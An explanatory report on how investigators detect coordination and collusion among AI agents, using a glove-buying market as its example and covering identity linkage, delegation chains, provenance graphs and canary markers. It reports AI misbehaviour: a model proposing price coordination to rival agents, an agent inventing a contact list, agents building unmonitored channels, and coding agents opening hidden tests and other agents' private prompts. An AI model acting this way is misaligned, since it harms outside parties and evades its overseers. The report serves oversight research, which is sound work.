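# Detecting coordinated behaviour among AI agents

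## What has to be shown before agents are said to act in concert

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model plans how to reach a goal, acts through tools such as a web browser or an ordering system, observes the result and plans again. Detecting coordination among agents means finding out whether several of them behaved alike because something linked them, and what the link was. Competition authorities have long faced the same problem with firms that raise their prices in the same week, and online shops face it with clusters of very positive reviews. The problem is harder with agents in one respect, because an operator can start hundreds of copies of one system in moments, and copies tend to behave alike even without contact.

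Each running copy of a model counts as a separate agent, so two instances of one model are two agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the same convention in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and the sponsor is the principal who creates the agent, pays for it or answers for it. If a ward manager tells an agent to order surgical gloves, the manager is its principal, and the hospital that pays for the agent and answers for what it buys is its sponsor.

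Suppose five purchasing agents on an online wholesale market are each buying gloves for a different hospital, and all five raise their bids within a minute of each other.

### Four explanations for similar behaviour

The agents may have communicated. One could have messaged the other four to propose a higher bid, but agents can also pass on information without sending a message. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file store. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with the list's name on it. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it.

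Common direction would mean that one party told all five agents to raise their bids. The agents would not need to communicate with each other, because each would receive the plan from the same source. In an extreme case, the five "hospitals" would be a single agent trading under five names.

Under common cause, an outside factor influences all five agents with no link between them. For example, a glove factory announces at ten that it is closing, all five agents read the news, and each concludes that gloves will soon cost more. Reid and colleagues call this correlated decision-making, list it among the risk factors of shared environments, and note that a shared model makes it stronger. They cite Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. So even agents from different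 vendors can make the same mistakes.

Finally, the match may be chance. Agents that change their bids often will sometimes change them together.

Agents act in concert when they adjust their actions to one another, or to a joint plan, in pursuit of a shared result. The agents may have done so if they communicated about their bids or if one party directed them. Bids that match because of a common cause or by chance do not qualify, however closely they match. Common direction can be hard to distinguish from common cause. If one buying office writes "raise your bid at ten" into five agents' instructions in order to corner the stock, the agents follow a joint plan. There is no joint plan if five hospitals separately buy the same software and its default settings raise bids whenever stock runs low, even though the instructions could be identical word for word in the two cases. Explanations can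 also overlap, as when agents read the same news and then message each other about it.

### Coordination and collusion

Most coordination among agents is authorised and useful. Coding tools start several worker agents and divide a task among them. Office assistants that serve different people encounter one another in shared documents and calendars. Outside these cases, Reid and colleagues found in consultations with industry that organisations in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of their study, compares coordinating agents to a team of people, who can achieve more together than apart.

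Collusion is the narrower case in which agents act in concert without authority, or in a way that harms those outside the group. If the five hospitals belong to one health authority, and its buying office has the agents pool their stock levels and bid together, that is coordination. It is collusion if the hospitals are independent and their agents agree to price out a sixth buyer and share the gloves afterwards. The market's records could show the same bids in both cases.

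Agents can coordinate without a principal ordering them to. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) relays a February 2026 report by Andon Labs about a simulated vending business, in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked". The same work points out that it may be impossible to ascribe intent in the traditional sense to such a system, and intent is one of the things investigators of human cartels look for. Even a reader with the full conversation has to decide where ordinary cooperation ends and collusion begins. In *Colosseum* (2026), a framework by Nakamura and colleagues for auditing collusion, a language model grades conversations from 0 to 5. Grade 2 means mild coordination that could be ordinary cooperation, and grade 4 means an explicit coalition or secrecy.

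### What the definitions count and leave out

One way to try to avoid the question of intent is to look only at who gains and who loses. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a definition of this kind by Foxabbott and colleagues (2023). Under that definition, one way for a whole set of agents to behave is collusive relative to another if it leaves every member of some group of two or more better off and every victim worse off. Foxabbott and colleagues meant the definition to require neither secrecy nor intention.

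Rose and colleagues raise three objections to the definition. They argue that it does require intention after all, because it presupposes that each agent has known, consistent preferences, which language models may lack. They also object that it fixes who is a victim and who is a colluder, although these roles can change. Finally, it omits communication, without which they think agents are merely coordinating or cooperating.

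The full definition from Rose and colleagues has three conditions. The members of a group must have communicated with one another. Each must then have taken a harmful action, with the platform's operator or another outside party deciding what counts as harm. The communication must also have caused the action, meaning that for each agent there is some message without which it would not have acted as it did. Testing this last condition would require deleting the message and rerunning the events, which is seldom possible. Rose and colleagues therefore use a weaker version that keeps the first two conditions but requires only a correlation between communication and harmful action. They use this version to test a detector that reads the models' internal states.

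In a footnote they offer a stronger alternative, Granger causality, which requires that past messages help predict later harmful actions. An investigator can check this in recorded data without rerunning anything, but it doesn't prove that the messages caused the actions.

The definitions can disagree, as the glove market shows. Suppose the five agents chatted on Monday about delivery slots, and on Tuesday each read about the factory closure and raised its bid, which priced out the sixth hospital. The working definition, as formally stated, requires only that the agents communicated and all took the harmful action, so the five would count as colluding. Under the Granger version, they would probably not count, since talk of delivery slots does not help to predict higher bids. But if one agent had forwarded the closure notice to the others a few seconds before they acted, such messages would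 predict the bids well, even if every agent was about to read the notice anyway. The predictive test also requires several comparable episodes, and an investigator studying a single morning has only one.

Both versions leave out some real cases. They require every member of the group to take the harmful action, which excludes an agent that carries the plan from one bidder to another but never bids. A larger gap is agents that share incentives but send no messages. Some of these agents are still covered, because Rose and colleagues count watching another agent's past actions as communication. That brings in most of what economists call tacit collusion, in which sellers learn from each other's prices that rivals will match a cut and follow a rise. The effect can be large. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins in markets with two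 or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, with no channel between the programs.

A group whose members neither talk to nor watch one another remains outside these criteria. Five agents running on the same model, each with orders to secure supply at any cost, could all arrive at a bid that shuts out the sixth hospital. Rose and colleagues would call this coordination, while it could count as collusion under a definition based on gains and losses. The choice of definition matters because an investigator who looks only for messages will find none and clear the group. The harm is still real, and the remedy is to change the orders or the model the agents share.

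The working definition is useful for screening because an investigator can apply it to ordinary logs. A finding that agents acted in concert requires something closer to the full definition, including evidence that the link between them affected what they did.

### The evidence, and who is in a position to see it

One of four kinds of evidence on whether agents acted in concert is who their principals are. If five purchasing agents all answer to the same sponsor, that sponsor could have directed them, but this does not show that it did.

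Data lineage is the path a piece of data takes from its origin through every agent and store that read it, changed it or passed it on. If a price ceiling from one hospital's private file turns up in another hospital's bid, there is a path from that file to the bid.

Timing covers when each agent acted and in what order. Bids from five agents within a minute suggest a common trigger. If four of the agents consistently bid about the same length of time after the fifth, that suggests they were following it.

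A resource domain is a set of files, services, accounts or systems under the same control that agents can read or change. Agents working in the same domain could use it to pass information to each other, and their use of it may leave traces.

How much of this an investigator can see depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

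Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. If a single health authority runs the five purchasing agents, its investigators can read their instructions, messages, tool calls and account records, and might even rerun the morning without a suspect message. Reid and colleagues still see three ways an attempt to assign responsibility can fail. The record may be incomplete. It may be complete but not show clearly which step was decisive. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions, and then only the group as a whole can be held responsible. An organisation may also be unable to see everything its agents do. Rose and colleagues note that in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents built channels between themselves that nobody monitored.

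Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. The glove market fits this setting naturally. Each hospital can see the inside of only its own agent. The market operator can see every bid and its time but not the reasoning behind it, unless the rules require members to hand over their logs. Reid and colleagues suggest that the operator watch the whole population for synchronised price moves and mutually reinforcing bids, and in one of their examples the market automatically suspends agents whose price rises match. This would stop a real cartel quickly, but it would also suspend all five purchasing agents on the morning of the factory closure, since news that reaches everyone at once produces the same pattern.

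In open environments, there is no central authority to issue identities to every agent or demand logs from their operators, and participants adopt common standards only if they choose to. An investigator may not know whose agent placed a bid, or whether an agent placed it at all. Investigators can still observe timing and the use of public services from outside. They can get evidence about principals and data lineage only if participants volunteer it, and participants with something to hide are the least likely to do so.

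### Null models, false positives and likelihood ratios

To judge whether five bids in one minute are evidence of coordination, an investigator needs to know how often uncoordinated agents would produce the same pattern. Investigators estimate that frequency with a null model, which has to account for common causes as well as chance. The result can depend almost entirely on how well the model accounts for both.

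How strongly simultaneous bids suggest coordination depends on the null model, which describes how the agents would behave without coordinating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five agents raises its bid once in an eight-hour trading day, at a random minute unrelated to the others. The probability that all five choose the same minute is (1/480)⁴, about one in 53 billion, so if they do, coordination looks all but certain. Now suppose that a supplier posts its stock levels at ten every morning, and that each agent independently has a 90% chance of raising its bid within the next minute. All five will then do so on 0.9⁵ of mornings, or about 59%, without coordinating.

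The false-positive rate is the share of uncoordinated cases that a test flags as coordinated. A test that flags every case in which all five agents raise their bids within a minute would have a false-positive rate of about 59% in the market with the morning stock notice and almost zero in the market without one. A rate measured in one setting therefore can't be assumed to hold in another until someone has checked that the same outside influences are at work.

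The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours coordination over no coordination. It is the probability of the evidence if the agents coordinate, divided by its probability if they do not. Suppose coordinating agents would raise their bids together on 95% of mornings. Against the null model with the stock notice, the ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.59, or about 1.6, which is weak evidence of coordination. Against the model of unrelated agents, it is about 50 billion. Neither figure is the probability that the five coordinated, which also depends on how common coordination was to begin with.

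When both accounts are fully specified, no test with the same false-positive rate misses fewer real cases than one based on the likelihood ratio. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result that Rose and colleagues build on. Investigators can seldom specify both accounts fully, because they do not know in advance which agents might belong to the group. Five agents can form 26 groups of two or more, and twenty can form more than a million. When the group's membership is unknown, Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case, and they suspect that none exists.

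## Linking agents to a common principal

Even twenty agents form too many possible groups for an investigator to test one by one. Identifying the principal behind each agent narrows the search. Agents that share a principal are not necessarily coordinating, but they are an obvious group to examine first. Most agents carry no label naming their principal, so investigators have to infer it from accounts, payments, credentials and network addresses.

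### From identifiers to groups

The operator of the glove market already holds much of this material. For each purchasing agent, it has an account with a name and email address, a payment card or bank account, the agent's login key, and the network address of every login. It may also have a credential showing which user sent the agent. The investigator collects all of these with their dates, because companies replace keys and internet providers give the same address to different customers over time.

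The next step is to decide which records refer to the same thing, which statisticians call record linkage. Card numbers can be checked for an exact match, but names are harder. "St Mary's Hospital" and "ST MARYS HOSP TRUST" may be one customer or two, and a rule loose enough to catch every misspelling will also link some different hospitals that have similar names.

The investigator then draws a graph, with a point for each agent, a point for each identifier, and a line from each agent to every identifier it used. Agents connected by any path of lines form a group. If agents A and B paid with the same card, and B and C used the same login key, all three belong to one group, even though A and C share no identifier.

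Some evidence that two agents share a principal is much stronger than other evidence. The likelihood ratio measures this strength as the probability of the evidence if the agents share a principal, divided by its probability if they don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents of the same hospital use the same payment card 60% of the time, while two agents of different hospitals do so in one pair out of 100,000. A shared card then has a likelihood ratio of 60,000. Suppose also that two agents of the same hospital share a network address 80% of the time, while two agents of different hospitals do so 2% of the time because several hospitals rent offices in the same building. A shared address then has a ratio of only 40. If one pair in 10,000 has a common principal, a shared address alone raises the probability for a given pair to about 0.4%, and a shared card alone raises it to about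 86%.

Real figures of this kind are scarce, so investigators often grade identifiers by judgement, asking who might share each one innocently and how hard it would be for a sponsor to avoid or fake it.

| Shared identifier | Who might share it innocently | How a sponsor could avoid or fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Office network address | Everyone behind the same internet connection or proxy service | Route traffic through another address, at little cost |
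| Wording of the agents' instructions | All customers of one software vendor | Reword them |
| Login key | Colleagues, or agents to which a developer gave the same key | Open a new account, or steal someone else's key |
| Payment card or bank account | Customers of a reseller or of a joint buying office | Obtain more cards, which takes money and may require passing a bank's identity checks |
| Signed delegation that names the user | Few people, unless someone copied the credential | Act through a front company; forging the signature requires the issuer's key |

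Finding a link between agents is stronger evidence of a common principal than finding no link is of independence. A sponsor who wants five agents to look independent will buy five cards, so an investigator learns little from finding no shared card. An outsider can also fake a link through a weak identifier, for instance by logging in from a rival's guest network.

### How one address merges two groups

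Grouping agents by connected paths can merge separate groups because of one coincidental link, and this problem grows with the size of the data. Suppose three agents share one hospital's payment card, two others carry delegations from a user at a second hospital, and one agent from each group logs in from the same office building. A grouping rule that treats all links alike would put all five agents in a single group.

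Those five agents form ten pairs. Four share a card or a delegation, and the other six are linked only through the office address. With two groups of a hundred agents each, a single shared address would create 10,000 new pairs of supposed partners. The investigator's report would show one large network, and a reader could not tell that it depended on one internet connection.

The investigator can discount any identifier that many accounts use, or refuse to merge two groups unless at least two independent identifiers connect them. A network address and a browser version count almost as one identifier if both come from the same office's computers. The investigator can also delete each identifier in turn to see whether the group stays connected without it. However, if a careful sponsor leaves only weak links, a strict rule will split a real group into pieces that look unrelated.

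### Delegation chains

A principal often acts through more than one agent. For example, a ward manager might ask an office agent to restock gloves. The office agent starts a sub-agent to compare prices, which starts another to place a bid. The market deals only with the last agent in the chain, so tracing its bid to the manager means following each handover backwards. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) divides a handover into identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, and delegation, which limits the authority that passes to each agent.

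Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, divides the problem more finely and warns against letting a single token or log entry stand for all of it. An agent's identity, its user's authority and its session are separate claims, and different parties check them in different ways:

- To confirm that a particular running agent is acting, the party at the other end of the connection, or a gateway in between, has the agent prove that it holds a secret key at that moment.
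- To confirm that a user or organisation authorised the task, the receiving agent or a policy checker examines a credential tied to the task, the user and the resource.
- To confirm that a message belongs to the current session, the receiver checks that nobody has replayed it from an earlier one.

In the glove market, the first check would show that the bidding agent holds a key registered to the hospital, but not that the manager wanted gloves. A token from the hospital could show that the manager approved 500 boxes, without showing that the program presenting it is the one she started. An unbroken session shows that the morning's messages belong together, but not who sent them or with what authority. In an earlier revision of the draft, Bu lists thirteen kinds of claim, including the scope of the delegation and whether it is still current.

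Some of the failures that Bu describes would mislead an investigator. An automated client's signing key may verify correctly, and a reader may take this as proof that a person approved the request. An approval may be genuine but date from after the action. Or an agent may present a valid, narrow delegation while also holding another credential that gives access to the same resource. The agent may have used that other credential, so an investigator who traces the delegation back could arrive at the wrong principal.

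Bu's text is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that one author has submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The revision of 17 August 2026 has no formal standing in the IETF's process and expires in February 2027. Bu addresses it to a proposed working group on agent communication protocols. In early July, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page listed the group as not yet chartered. At a session on 23 July, participants favoured creating the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38, Forkast reported. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) describe such shows of hands as non-binding. Bu's distinctions concern what a piece of evidence proves, so investigators can use them whether or not anyone adopts a protocol.

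*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a formal result that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines the verification of every agent after it. If the price-comparing agent in the middle has no verifiable credential, the market can authenticate the bidder and still be unable to trace it to the manager.

Delegation chains can also branch. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that represents delegations as a graph and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent line of authority to it remains. Such an agent may serve two principals at once. A method that assigns each agent only one principal would misclassify it, and could also merge both principals' other agents into one group.

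### Proposals for identifying agents

Investigators would have less to infer if agents stated whom they act for in a form that others can check. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user granted permission for the specific actions. The user creates a digital authorisation for one agent, and the service that receives a request checks it. The authorisation could be based on an email account, an account inside an organisation or a stronger digital identity. This choice matters to an investigator because one person can quickly open dozens of email accounts, which could make agents with a common principal appear to act for different users.

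Existing login technology can partly link agents to a principal. OAuth 2.0, a widely used framework, lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. According to the survey *AI Identity* (April 2026), OAuth assumes that the person consents at the time and that authority passes in one step, from one program to one service. But agents often act long after their user has left, and they pass work to other agents. Without changes to OAuth, an agent either replays its user's token or uses a broad, permanent key, and either way accountability is lost. The survey found no production-ready standard that traces authority through several agents back to a person in a way that every service along the chain can verify.

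*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, proposes filling the gap by combining existing standards. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, unique within the organisation or network that issues it, and a short-lived credential that proves the agent controls the identifier. When an agent acts for a user, its access token names the agent in one field and the user in another. A service that needs to call another service exchanges the token for a new, narrower one instead of passing on the original. Each audit entry has to record at least the agent, the user if there is one, the resource, the requested action, the decision on it, the time, and a number that links related events.

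With logs like these, the glove market's operator could group all bids by user with a simple query. The method works best inside one organisation, because an identifier may be unique only within its issuer's domain. A sponsor whose agents carry different identifiers in two domains can look like two sponsors.

This proposal has advanced further than Bu's. An IETF working group on the identity of software workloads adopted it, and by September 2026 a working-group draft had replaced the original by Kasselman and colleagues. The new draft is not yet a finished standard.

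Other proposals attach the user at different points. *AAuth Bootstrap* (Hardt, 2026), an April draft, describes a setup procedure that uses a server that vouches for the user to tie the user to an agent identity issued by the agent's vendor. Payment companies start from the purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses a cryptographic fingerprint to tie a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants. A signed payment authorisation would be a much better link than a card number, because it connects the payer to that particular order. None of these schemes helps with an operator who doesn't use them.

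### Anthropic's fraudulent accounts

In practice, investigators still work mostly from the older kinds of identifier. In one public example, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It alleged that they were doing this for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic does not claim that an autonomous agent operated every account, but linking accounts to a sponsor is the same task whether a script or an agent uses them.

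The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which may not look unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns from the pattern across accounts. Variations of one prompt, harmless in itself, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The company says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence" through correlated network addresses, request metadata (information sent with a request alongside its text) and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

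| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence specific to the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of varied types; metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure indicators; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

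Linking accounts to each other and identifying who controls them are separate inferences. Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic suggest that accounts belong together, but do not reveal to whom. Metadata that matched staff profiles identified the group. Anthropic's description of the DeepSeek campaign, by far the smallest, includes both kinds of evidence. For MiniMax, which produced about four fifths of the exchanges, Anthropic mentions no shared payments.

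It does mention that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the accounts sent nearly half their traffic to that model within 24 hours. A central decision would explain this well. But ordinary customers also move to new models, and without knowing how many did so that day, a reader can't tell how unusual the switch was.

Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories bought access from proxy services that resell it. These services run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The shared payment methods are therefore ambiguous. If a reseller paid for all the accounts, a shared card identifies the reseller but does not show which requests came from a laboratory.

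Outsiders could check very little of this. The post contains no network addresses, list of accounts or samples of the metadata, and Anthropic does not say how many accounts it might have grouped wrongly. The company said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, who may have been able to test them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations, and none of the three laboratories had responded when TechInformed published its account. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. This makes the charge against DeepSeek more plausible but does not confirm that these accounts were DeepSeek's.

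Anthropic made a second accusation in June, claiming in a letter to two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. A spokesperson declined to give details, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-linked newspaper Global Times, quotes a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He attributes the charge to anxiety about losing technological dominance and points out that distillation is a common technique. Neither point is evidence about who controlled the accounts, and nobody can dispute Anthropic's attribution in detail while the identifiers stay private.

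### Resold, stolen and shared credentials

Resellers make it harder to identify the customer behind a group of agents. The company that runs a proxy network controls all its accounts, so grouping them under that company is correct, but it doesn't show which customer sent each request. Since one account may carry traffic for several customers, an investigator has to group individual requests instead. Repeated prompts are one way to link requests, although unrelated people also copy prompts from the same tutorial.

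A stolen credential creates a false link. If a thief's agent bids with the hospital's key, the log attributes the bid to the hospital. Kasselman and colleagues advise against permanent access keys partly because anyone who holds such a key can use it, and nothing in it identifies the holder. They prefer credentials that expire quickly and require the agent to sign each message with a private key that it never sends, so someone who finds an old token in a crash report gains little. The IETF's *Channel-Bound Agent Acceptance* (2026), another draft, covers valid credentials that are used for a different task, customer or agent than the one they were issued for. It proposes that a service accept an agent only if the grant of authority, the proof of the key and the connection all describe the same interaction.

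Deliberately sharing a credential among agents links them to a common principal but makes their coordination harder to study. Suppose a hospital gives one key to forty agents that bid in a market. The market's log records all their bids under one customer, which is very strong evidence of a common sponsor. But an investigator can no longer tell which agent placed which bid, or even whether there were forty agents or one, and so can't determine whether the agents influenced each other.

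A well-designed system can also hide which agent made a request. Some tools keep service credentials with an intermediary so that the agent never handles them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes one such tool, MiniScope. This protects the credentials, but the service may then be able to identify only the intermediary. In that case, the only record of which agent requested what is the intermediary's log, if it keeps one.

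### The cost in privacy

Making agents easier to link also makes their users easier to track. A market operator that can group agents by user can also see what each user buys, when they work and which other services they use. Most of the people whose agents are linked will have done nothing wrong, and a group based on an office address will include people who only rent a room in the building.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend that tokens disclose as little personal information as possible, that logs hold a token's identifier or fingerprint instead of the full token, and that services pass on narrower tokens, partly so that activity is harder to correlate. Investigators can still use a fingerprint to match log entries for the same token. But they need to correlate activity across services to show that agents on two markets have the same sponsor, so the privacy measure hinders the investigation.

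As a compromise, Bu considers a handle that can be used to recognise a returning person only within a stated scope. The glove market could tell that the same person was behind Monday's bid and Tuesday's. If another market with a different scope held a different handle for her, comparing the two handles would not show whether they belonged to the same person.

If an issuer keeps the key to such handles, investigators could ask it to identify the people behind a few suspicious accounts without exposing anyone else. The issuer would have considerable power over the investigation and the users. It would also need a standard for granting requests, and it could reasonably refuse those about accounts linked only by a single shared address.

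## Tracing data from one agent to another

An investigator has to trace the data itself to find out what passed between two agents, because agents with the same sponsor may never exchange anything and agents of rival hospitals may exchange a great deal. This requires a machine-searchable record of what each agent read and wrote.

### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph is a network diagram of that record. It has a node for each agent, each action and each data item, such as a file, a message or a database entry. Each action has a link to the agent that took it, and three other kinds of edge show how data moved:

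- A "wrote" edge runs from an action to the data item it produced.
- A "read" edge runs from a data item to the action that used it.
- A "derived from" edge links a data item to its source, such as a summary to the report it condenses.

Much of this vocabulary comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a general standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for recording the origins of data. The standard defines an "agent" as anyone or anything that is responsible for an activity, so one graph can include a hospital, its ward manager and the purchasing agent that acts for her.

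Records that an agent read one item and wrote another do not by themselves establish that the second derives from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a purchasing agent can open a rival's price list but ignore it when placing a bid.

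*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agent systems, labels each edge by how it was established. The software that runs the agents can log reads and writes directly, but a person or a model has to infer influence afterwards. Edges that an agent declares itself are the weakest, because an agent can cite a passage it never used or act on a memory it never mentions.

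### Paths that follow the clock

Suppose purchasing agents A and B can both open a shared file of delivery notes, and A writes its hospital's price ceiling into the file at 10:00. If B reads the file at 10:05, a path runs from A through the file to B. If B read the file only at 9:55, there is no path, because A had not yet written the ceiling.

Now suppose that B read the file at 10:05 but had sent its only message to a third agent, C, at 10:02. B could not have passed the ceiling to C, because it wrote to C before learning it. A diagram without times would still link A to B and B to C, suggesting that the ceiling could have reached C. *Temporal networks as a modeling framework* (2021) treats this effect of timing as one of the most fundamental differences between networks with and without times. *Network reachability of real-world contact sequences* points out that only a path whose steps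 follow one another in time can carry information. Such a path may run in only one direction, so that A can reach B while B cannot reach A.

To find every agent that the ceiling could have reached, a program goes through the log in time order and keeps a list of everything that might contain the ceiling. The list starts with A and the file at 10:00. When an agent reads an item on the list, the program adds the agent. When an agent on the list writes a file or sends a message, the program adds that file or message. *Assigning times to minimise reachability in temporal graphs* (2018) calls the resulting set of nodes the temporal reachability set.

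The way a log records time can change whether a search finds a path. If the log records only the minute, A's write and B's read may carry the same time. A strict search, which requires each step to come later than the one before, would miss a real path in this case, while a weak search, which allows equal times, might report a path that doesn't exist. Clocks in different organisations can also differ. If B's clock runs ten minutes slow, its read at 10:05 appears in its log as 9:55.

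Files also change. If agent D replaces a file's contents at 10:03, B's read at 10:05 returns D's text, so the program has to treat each version of a file as a separate data item. Some researchers also require the steps of a path to follow each other quickly, but that rule could miss paths through agents, which can keep a note in memory for weeks.

The search tends to find too many paths because it counts everything an agent has read as passed on. In a busy shared workspace, almost every agent will have a path to every other, so a path is only weak evidence that data passed between two agents.

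### A recorded network of coding agents

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, built graphs of this kind for 1,902 runs of small programming tasks. The nodes were agents and files, and the edges were timestamped messages, reads and writes. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most runs used teams of up to eight agents, and one set used up to sixteen. In one task, each agent held part of a specification and the team had to piece the whole together. In the other, the team built a chain of processing steps, and each agent owned one or more steps and had to agree with its neighbours on how to hand over data.

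The density of the network depended largely on the task. In teams of eight, the average agent had repeated contact with 5.5 of the seven other agents on the shared specification and with 3.0 on the chain. In teams of sixteen on a longer chain, it had repeated contact with 0.28 of the other fifteen. Agents that are working together can look almost fully connected or almost unconnected, so an investigator needs to know their task before interpreting the number of links.

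When teams grew from eight to sixteen agents, messages to a named colleague fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, but messages to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0, so the combined total barely changed. Files can also replace messages. In one later batch of eight-agent runs, a rule that all shared information had to go through files cut direct messages from 134 per run to 26. An investigator who counted only direct messages would wrongly conclude that these teams had mostly stopped coordinating.

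The graphs also did not reveal a leader. In some teams, Destefanis and Aste told one agent that it was the coordinator, but that agent did not become a hub in the message graph. On the shared specification with eight agents, a statistical filter for channels with a disproportionate share of traffic found none among 1,170. The absence of a hub is therefore poor evidence that agents have no joint plan.

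Baselines are also hard to establish. Destefanis and Aste ran many configurations twice with identical prompts, and one configuration averaged 31.4 messages per run the first time and 2.0 the second. Message counts varied much less in the chain task. An investigator who estimates normal traffic from a few runs of a loosely structured task could be wrong by a factor of fifteen.

Contact did not guarantee agreement either. When eight agents split an eight-step calculation, all ten runs failed because two neighbouring agents each held half of a rule about when to round. The agents had discussed rounding in every run. The graph records that agents exchanged messages but not the content of those messages, so Destefanis and Aste needed the specification and the transcripts to explain the failure.

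Agents also read files not meant for them. Nothing in the main collection stopped them from leaving their working folders, and in 234 runs they opened the hidden tests that graded their work. In 129 runs an agent opened another agent's private prompt. In 18 runs agents read files from a different run, and in 16 of those the files included a finished solution. An investigator could wrongly attribute similar code from two such teams to their shared model when one team had read the other's work.

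To measure this tendency, Destefanis and Aste repeated part of the experiment with decoy files that contained only a marked placeholder. Without being told to, an agent opened the decoy for the hidden tests in 80% of these 244 runs, and one opened the decoy for another agent's prompt in 66%.

When an agent reads or writes a file by typing a system command, the graphs have no edge for it. Destefanis and Aste found ten runs with a missing write and consider the undercount slight. But the number of missing reads is unknown, because a read doesn't leave behind a new file that someone could find later, as a write does.

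### Access, receipt and influence

A statement that data passed from A to B can mean three things, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| B could have received the data | B had access to the place where A left it, and a path in time order leads from A to B | The investigator goes by who was meant to have access |
| B did receive it | A log shows that B read it, or a marker planted in the data turns up in B's prompts or output | The investigator takes a missing marker as proof that B received nothing |
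| B acted on it | A similar agent that did not receive the data behaves differently | The other agent differs from B in some further way |

Each agent's prompt in the coding teams was designed to be private, but any agent on the team could open it. This is why access has to be determined from the permissions in force at the time.

A read log is good evidence of receipt if it is complete and nobody has altered it. Without such a log, investigators can plant a marker, or canary, a string too unusual to appear by accident. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes markers that end in six random letters or digits. There are about 2.2 billion such endings, so any two given markers will almost never match. But the number of pairs grows quickly as markers are added, and among 50,000 markers of one kind the chance of at least one match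 is 44%, which a longer ending would reduce.

The markers sit in configuration files where real passwords would be, and are supposed to be indistinguishable from them. But each begins with "canary" and doesn't match any real key format, so a capable model might well recognise one and leave it alone.

A marker also has to be new, because a model may have learned a well-known phrase in training. *AgentSecBench* (2026) handles this by pairing each test with a control in which the marker is absent. If the marker appears in the output only when someone has planted it, the model did not get it from its training data.

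Markers can also help investigators who see an agent only from outside. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose that an authorised party place a marker, such as an odd reference code, where an agent will read it. The company hosting the agent's model then searches its logs for that code within a narrow time window. They designed the method to find the account behind an agent, but it could also trace data between agents. If the glove market put a code on a page that only A could open, and the hosting company found the code in B's session, the data must have travelled from A to B, even if nobody logged the route. The method needs the hosting company's cooperation, and it does not cover agents whose operators run the model themselves.

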